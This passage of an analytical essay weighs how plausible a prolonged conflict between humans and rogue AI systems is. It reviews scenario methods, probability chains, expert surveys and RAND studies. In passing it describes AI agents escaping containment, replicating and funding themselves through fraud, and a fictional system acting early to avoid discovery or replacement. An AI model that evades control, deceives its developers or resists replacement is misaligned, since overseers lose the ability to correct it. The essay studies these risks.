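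His writings suggest that he feared human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay in which he compares building advanced AI to inviting conquest by a stronger civilisation and praises the warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas. He had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group. It added that people with serious fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard.

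Other incidents are harder to interpret. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) reports two arrests but no confirmed link to the first attack, and says violence tied to anti-AI views remains rare. In December, Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) described a man who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after the chatbot had annoyed him.

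Many people think that AI might kill everyone, yet hardly any of them have attacked anyone. That fear is a stronger motive for violence than affection for a chatbot, so it would be surprising if people who merely like AI systems were much readier to fight. Still, a single attacker from a small movement can do a lot of damage, and a few attacks on data centres could lead companies and governments to treat every critic of AI as a threat.

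So far, the two groups have mostly not fought each other. Both the #keep4o campaigners and the man accused of the firebombing were angry at OpenAI, the campaigners because it had taken a model away and the man, it seems, because it was building more powerful ones. There is some direct hostility between people who work on AI and people attached to it. Wu records that an OpenAI employee wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". The polarisation in the scenarios would require many more people to see each other, rather than OpenAI, as the enemy.

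## How the plausibility of these scenarios is judged

A scenario can fit the recorded incidents and the survey data on human supporters and still be very unlikely. Researchers judge plausibility in four main ways. They check whether a scenario's assumptions contradict each other, multiply the probabilities of its steps, ask experts and forecasters, or compare its events with physical and economic limits. They have mostly applied these methods to AI catastrophe or extinction, so the results are only indirect evidence about lasting conflict.

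### Removing contradictory assumptions

In its morphological analysis, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cut its 25 factors to nine, mainly because its team saw the others as causes or effects of these nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether anyone knows how to align systems too capable for people to supervise. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded every set containing a pair or triplet of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

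CFG describes four of these exclusions. One rules out an escalating government race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't yet speed up research, because the team thought AI wouldn't become a national security priority without that ability. The four exclusions, applied exactly as printed, leave 210 of the 512 sets. The team then reduced these to ten storylines by grouping similar sets and choosing those most relevant to policy, so the narrowing depended much more on its judgement than on logic.

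Some of the exclusions also don't match their explanations. CFG writes that it left out worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. But the pair it lists as excluded is open models with inadequate guardrails, the conditions under which misuse is most likely. This is probably a mistake, but readers can't be sure which worlds the team removed.

CFG also dropped the worlds in which AI can't automate research and nobody has solved alignment, because misalignment seems less critical when systems are weaker. This exclusion matters more for a long conflict, since rogue agents in these worlds might survive for years without being able to win. The dropped worlds are internally consistent and make up a quarter of the 512. The Ottawa workshop's organisers left out much the same cases. None of CFG's nine questions covers whether AI systems act together, own resources or have human supporters.

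A consistency check can rule out a scenario, but it can't show how likely the remaining ones are, and CFG chose not to assign likelihoods. The check also covers only the possibilities the team thinks of. CFG first assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict, then wrote a second ending after outside experts suggested that the rivalry could instead last for years without direct fighting.

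### Multiplying the steps

If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 3%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

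| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
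| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most for a long conflict. On his original numbers, there is about an 8% chance that AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage but don't permanently disempower humanity. That 8% includes cases where people regain control within a week or fight for twenty years. A long war that the AI side eventually won would fall within the 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The chance of a long conflict by this route is therefore at most about 14% on his figures, which don't separate long conflicts from short ones. The chain also leaves out weaker rogue agents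 that do less damage, and agents that people release on purpose.

#### Objections to chains

Yudkowsky calls one common error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is from the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly not independent. A candidate who survives the first two is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the third should go up.

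If the first of five steps in an AI scenario has a 50% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 20%, compared with 3% if every step is given a 50% chance. People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so each step they add lowers the total. The number of steps depends partly on how the argument is presented. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for instance, rearranges Carlsmith's premises and lists situational awareness (a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use) as a separate precondition.

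An outcome is more likely when it can happen in several ways. Four independent routes, each with a 3% chance, give about a 12% chance together. A rogue AI population could start with a theft, an escape, an open release or a deliberate launch, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps in only one of these scenarios underestimates the chance that such a population appears at all.

A chain of steps can also make a scenario look too likely. Leaving out a step is equivalent to giving it a probability of 100%, and stories of long conflict often leave out why the two sides don't settle. Small errors also multiply. If the true probability of each of the five steps were 40% instead of 50%, the combined probability would be about 1%, and at 60% it would be nearly 8%. The method is better for showing where two people disagree than for producing a reliable figure.

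### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

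An invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of diplomatic relations can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. A suspension alone seems to lack a cause, and an invasion supplies one. The added detail makes the story more coherent, but it also rules out the other ways relations might have broken down.

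Narratives about AI have the same effect on a much larger scale. A story with twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 12% chance of being right in every detail. The story of Agent-4 and its host states includes the date of a drone attack and the terms on which three AI systems divide the universe, and it almost certainly won't all happen as written. The broader idea that a rogue AI might find governments willing to host it could still be right, because that could happen in thousands of other ways.

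Separating a story's general claim from its details helps in judging its plausibility. Somebody could assign a probability, for example, to the claim that a rogue AI finds at least one host state and survives there for a year. The details are still useful for finding gaps, because a writer who has to say who repairs the servers may notice that nobody in the story can.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

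#### The newest panel figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers that its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. At its launch in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median answers depended on how fast AI improves.

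| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

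In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A forecast of what other people will say can differ greatly from a forecast of what will happen.

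#### AI researchers and security professionals

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and was still the most recent large survey of its kind in early 2026. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer to each question was 5% or 10%.

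Researchers asked about "future AI advances" causing such an outcome gave a median of 5%. Those asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it gave a median of 10%, although every case of the second kind is also a case of the first. This looks a lot like the Istanbul result, since the narrower question is more specific about the cause. The two medians come from different groups of researchers, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so chance may explain part of the gap.

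Another question asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* gives a 69% chance that the median probability for the worst outcome will exceed 5% in the next survey, so it too forecasts opinion rather than the outcome itself.

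The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of American national security professionals, including retired officers and former senior officials. A third of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Two fifths saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. The institute's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

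#### What the figures say about a long conflict

None of these surveys reports results for a question about a long conflict between humans and an AI side. Their figures therefore place only loose limits on the probability of such a conflict, and they do not always provide an upper limit.

The questions about catastrophe cover many events that aren't such conflicts, for example a terrorist using an AI system to design a pathogen. They also leave out most long wars. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population in six years, far below the LEAP panel's threshold. A conflict with AI systems that killed 20 million people a year for thirty years would kill 600 million without ever meeting that threshold. The survey of security professionals uses a threshold of 10 million deaths, which would include this conflict but not a chronic struggle with few deaths. That survey's question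 about loss of control comes closest, but "no way to regain it" excludes any conflict that humans could eventually win.

Both 2026 surveys are also limited by their timing, because they closed before the public learned of July's attack on Hugging Face. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, is sure that such incidents would have influenced its results.

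A better question for forecasters would state a condition and a duration, such as "If authorities confirm a self-financing group of at least 10,000 rogue agents, what is the chance that some of them will still be running two years later despite efforts to remove them?"

### What RAND's review finds wrong with forecasting

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people predict when AGI will arrive. They found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models had all moved earlier over five years. They consider this shift meaningful but have much less confidence in specific dates.

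Critics' most basic objection is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Success with short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In another exercise, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion.

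Definitions cause some of the disagreement. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Influential models of AI progress come from individuals or small teams, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempts by outsiders to reproduce them. Tests of AI ability soon become too easy, and some of their questions leak into training data. Forecasts can also change what they predict, because an early predicted date attracts investment and talent that may bring AGI sooner.

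These problems are probably worse for conflict scenarios than for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Those forecasts can at least draw on measurable inputs, such as the computing power that companies buy. Nobody collects comparable figures on how long rogue agents survive or how many people would shelter them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to organise scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to ask how the odds would change under different policies. This is sensible for preparation, but planners can't prepare for everything, and they still need some view of which scenario is more likely when choosing between two alarming ones.

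RAND's review was partly an experiment in which language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The team corrected invented citations and overconfident claims, and saw no sign of a consistent bias in the models' errors. Still, the review warns about the independence of forecasts while relying on products of the companies whose progress it assesses.

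### Physical and economic limits

A scenario is also implausible if it requires more of something than exists in the world. A 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer tested scenarios of human extinction this way, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

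The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, though industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

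Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions from others
- the ability to keep going without people once society collapsed

An AI with the first three but not the fourth could do enormous harm, but it would then stop functioning unless it spared the people who maintain it. That is close to the condition for a long conflict. But extinction is much harder to achieve than victory. An AI side can win without killing everyone, because a few hundred thousand scattered survivors could hardly fight a war.

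The same kind of check works for a long conflict, although the limits are different. If an AI-only community couldn't make or buy chips, and a fifth of its remaining chips failed every year, it would have about half left after three years and about a tenth after ten. A scenario in which it fights for a decade therefore has to include a source of replacements. The human coalition also has limits, such as how long cities can manage without working networks.

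These checks are most convincing when they use measured quantities, and weaker when they extend past human behaviour to AI systems. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. That is a good argument about wars between states, but deterrence may work less well on a rogue AI.

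### Too ordinary or too fast for a war

#### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to build useful products and change how they work, and because law and caution slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system gets power only if people give it access to money, machines and decisions. People would normally give it that access after it had proved reliable with less at stake. Audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes would then keep people in control.

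Sarma and colleagues summarise evidence that AI spreads slowly. If they are right, most of the scenarios in which AI systems run factories and armies within a few years are wrong. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into large gains in productivity. In an experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the tools but believed they were 20% faster. Danish data up to early 2024 showed that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market. The last two results are old by the standards of AI, and they are weak evidence about agents that can now work for hours on their own.

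People who expect faster change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that more capable systems could solve many of the problems that delay their own adoption. They add that they would expect slow early gains even from a technology that later transforms the economy. The two camps are closer than they first seemed. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon.

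The events of July 2026 partly support each side. Ordinary security measures failed to contain OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI could shut them down once it discovered the attack, because they had no power of their own. Slow adoption also gives less protection against rogue replication than against a takeover of industry, because a group of agents that funds itself through fraud and runs on rented servers doesn't need hospitals or ministries to adopt AI first.

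#### A superior AI would win too quickly

The opposite objection is that a war would be over before people could organise. Sarma and colleagues describe the reasoning. If AI systems can do most AI research, each generation helps build the next, and years of progress might take months or weeks. This could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed. An AI far more capable than people would then attack only when it was sure to win, or take control without fighting.

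This is a serious objection to stories in which people hold out for years against a superintelligence that already has factories and weapons. It is less convincing when the AI can't choose when to act. Agent-4 acts early because OpenBrain is about to discover its real aims, and a system that expects its developer to replace it might also prefer a poor chance of success to none. The objection also depends on better planning quickly producing robots, chips and electricity. Some researchers expect bottlenecks even in the development of intelligence, with superintelligence arriving a decade or more after AI that can fully automate research.

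AI research and adoption can also proceed at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues discuss a future in which capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories while the economy changes slowly. An AI side that emerged in that future might plan far better than any human government but own no power stations or chip factories. A long conflict seems more plausible there than in a future where research and adoption are both slow or both fast. Slow change in both would favour human containment, while fast change in both would favour a quick AI victory.
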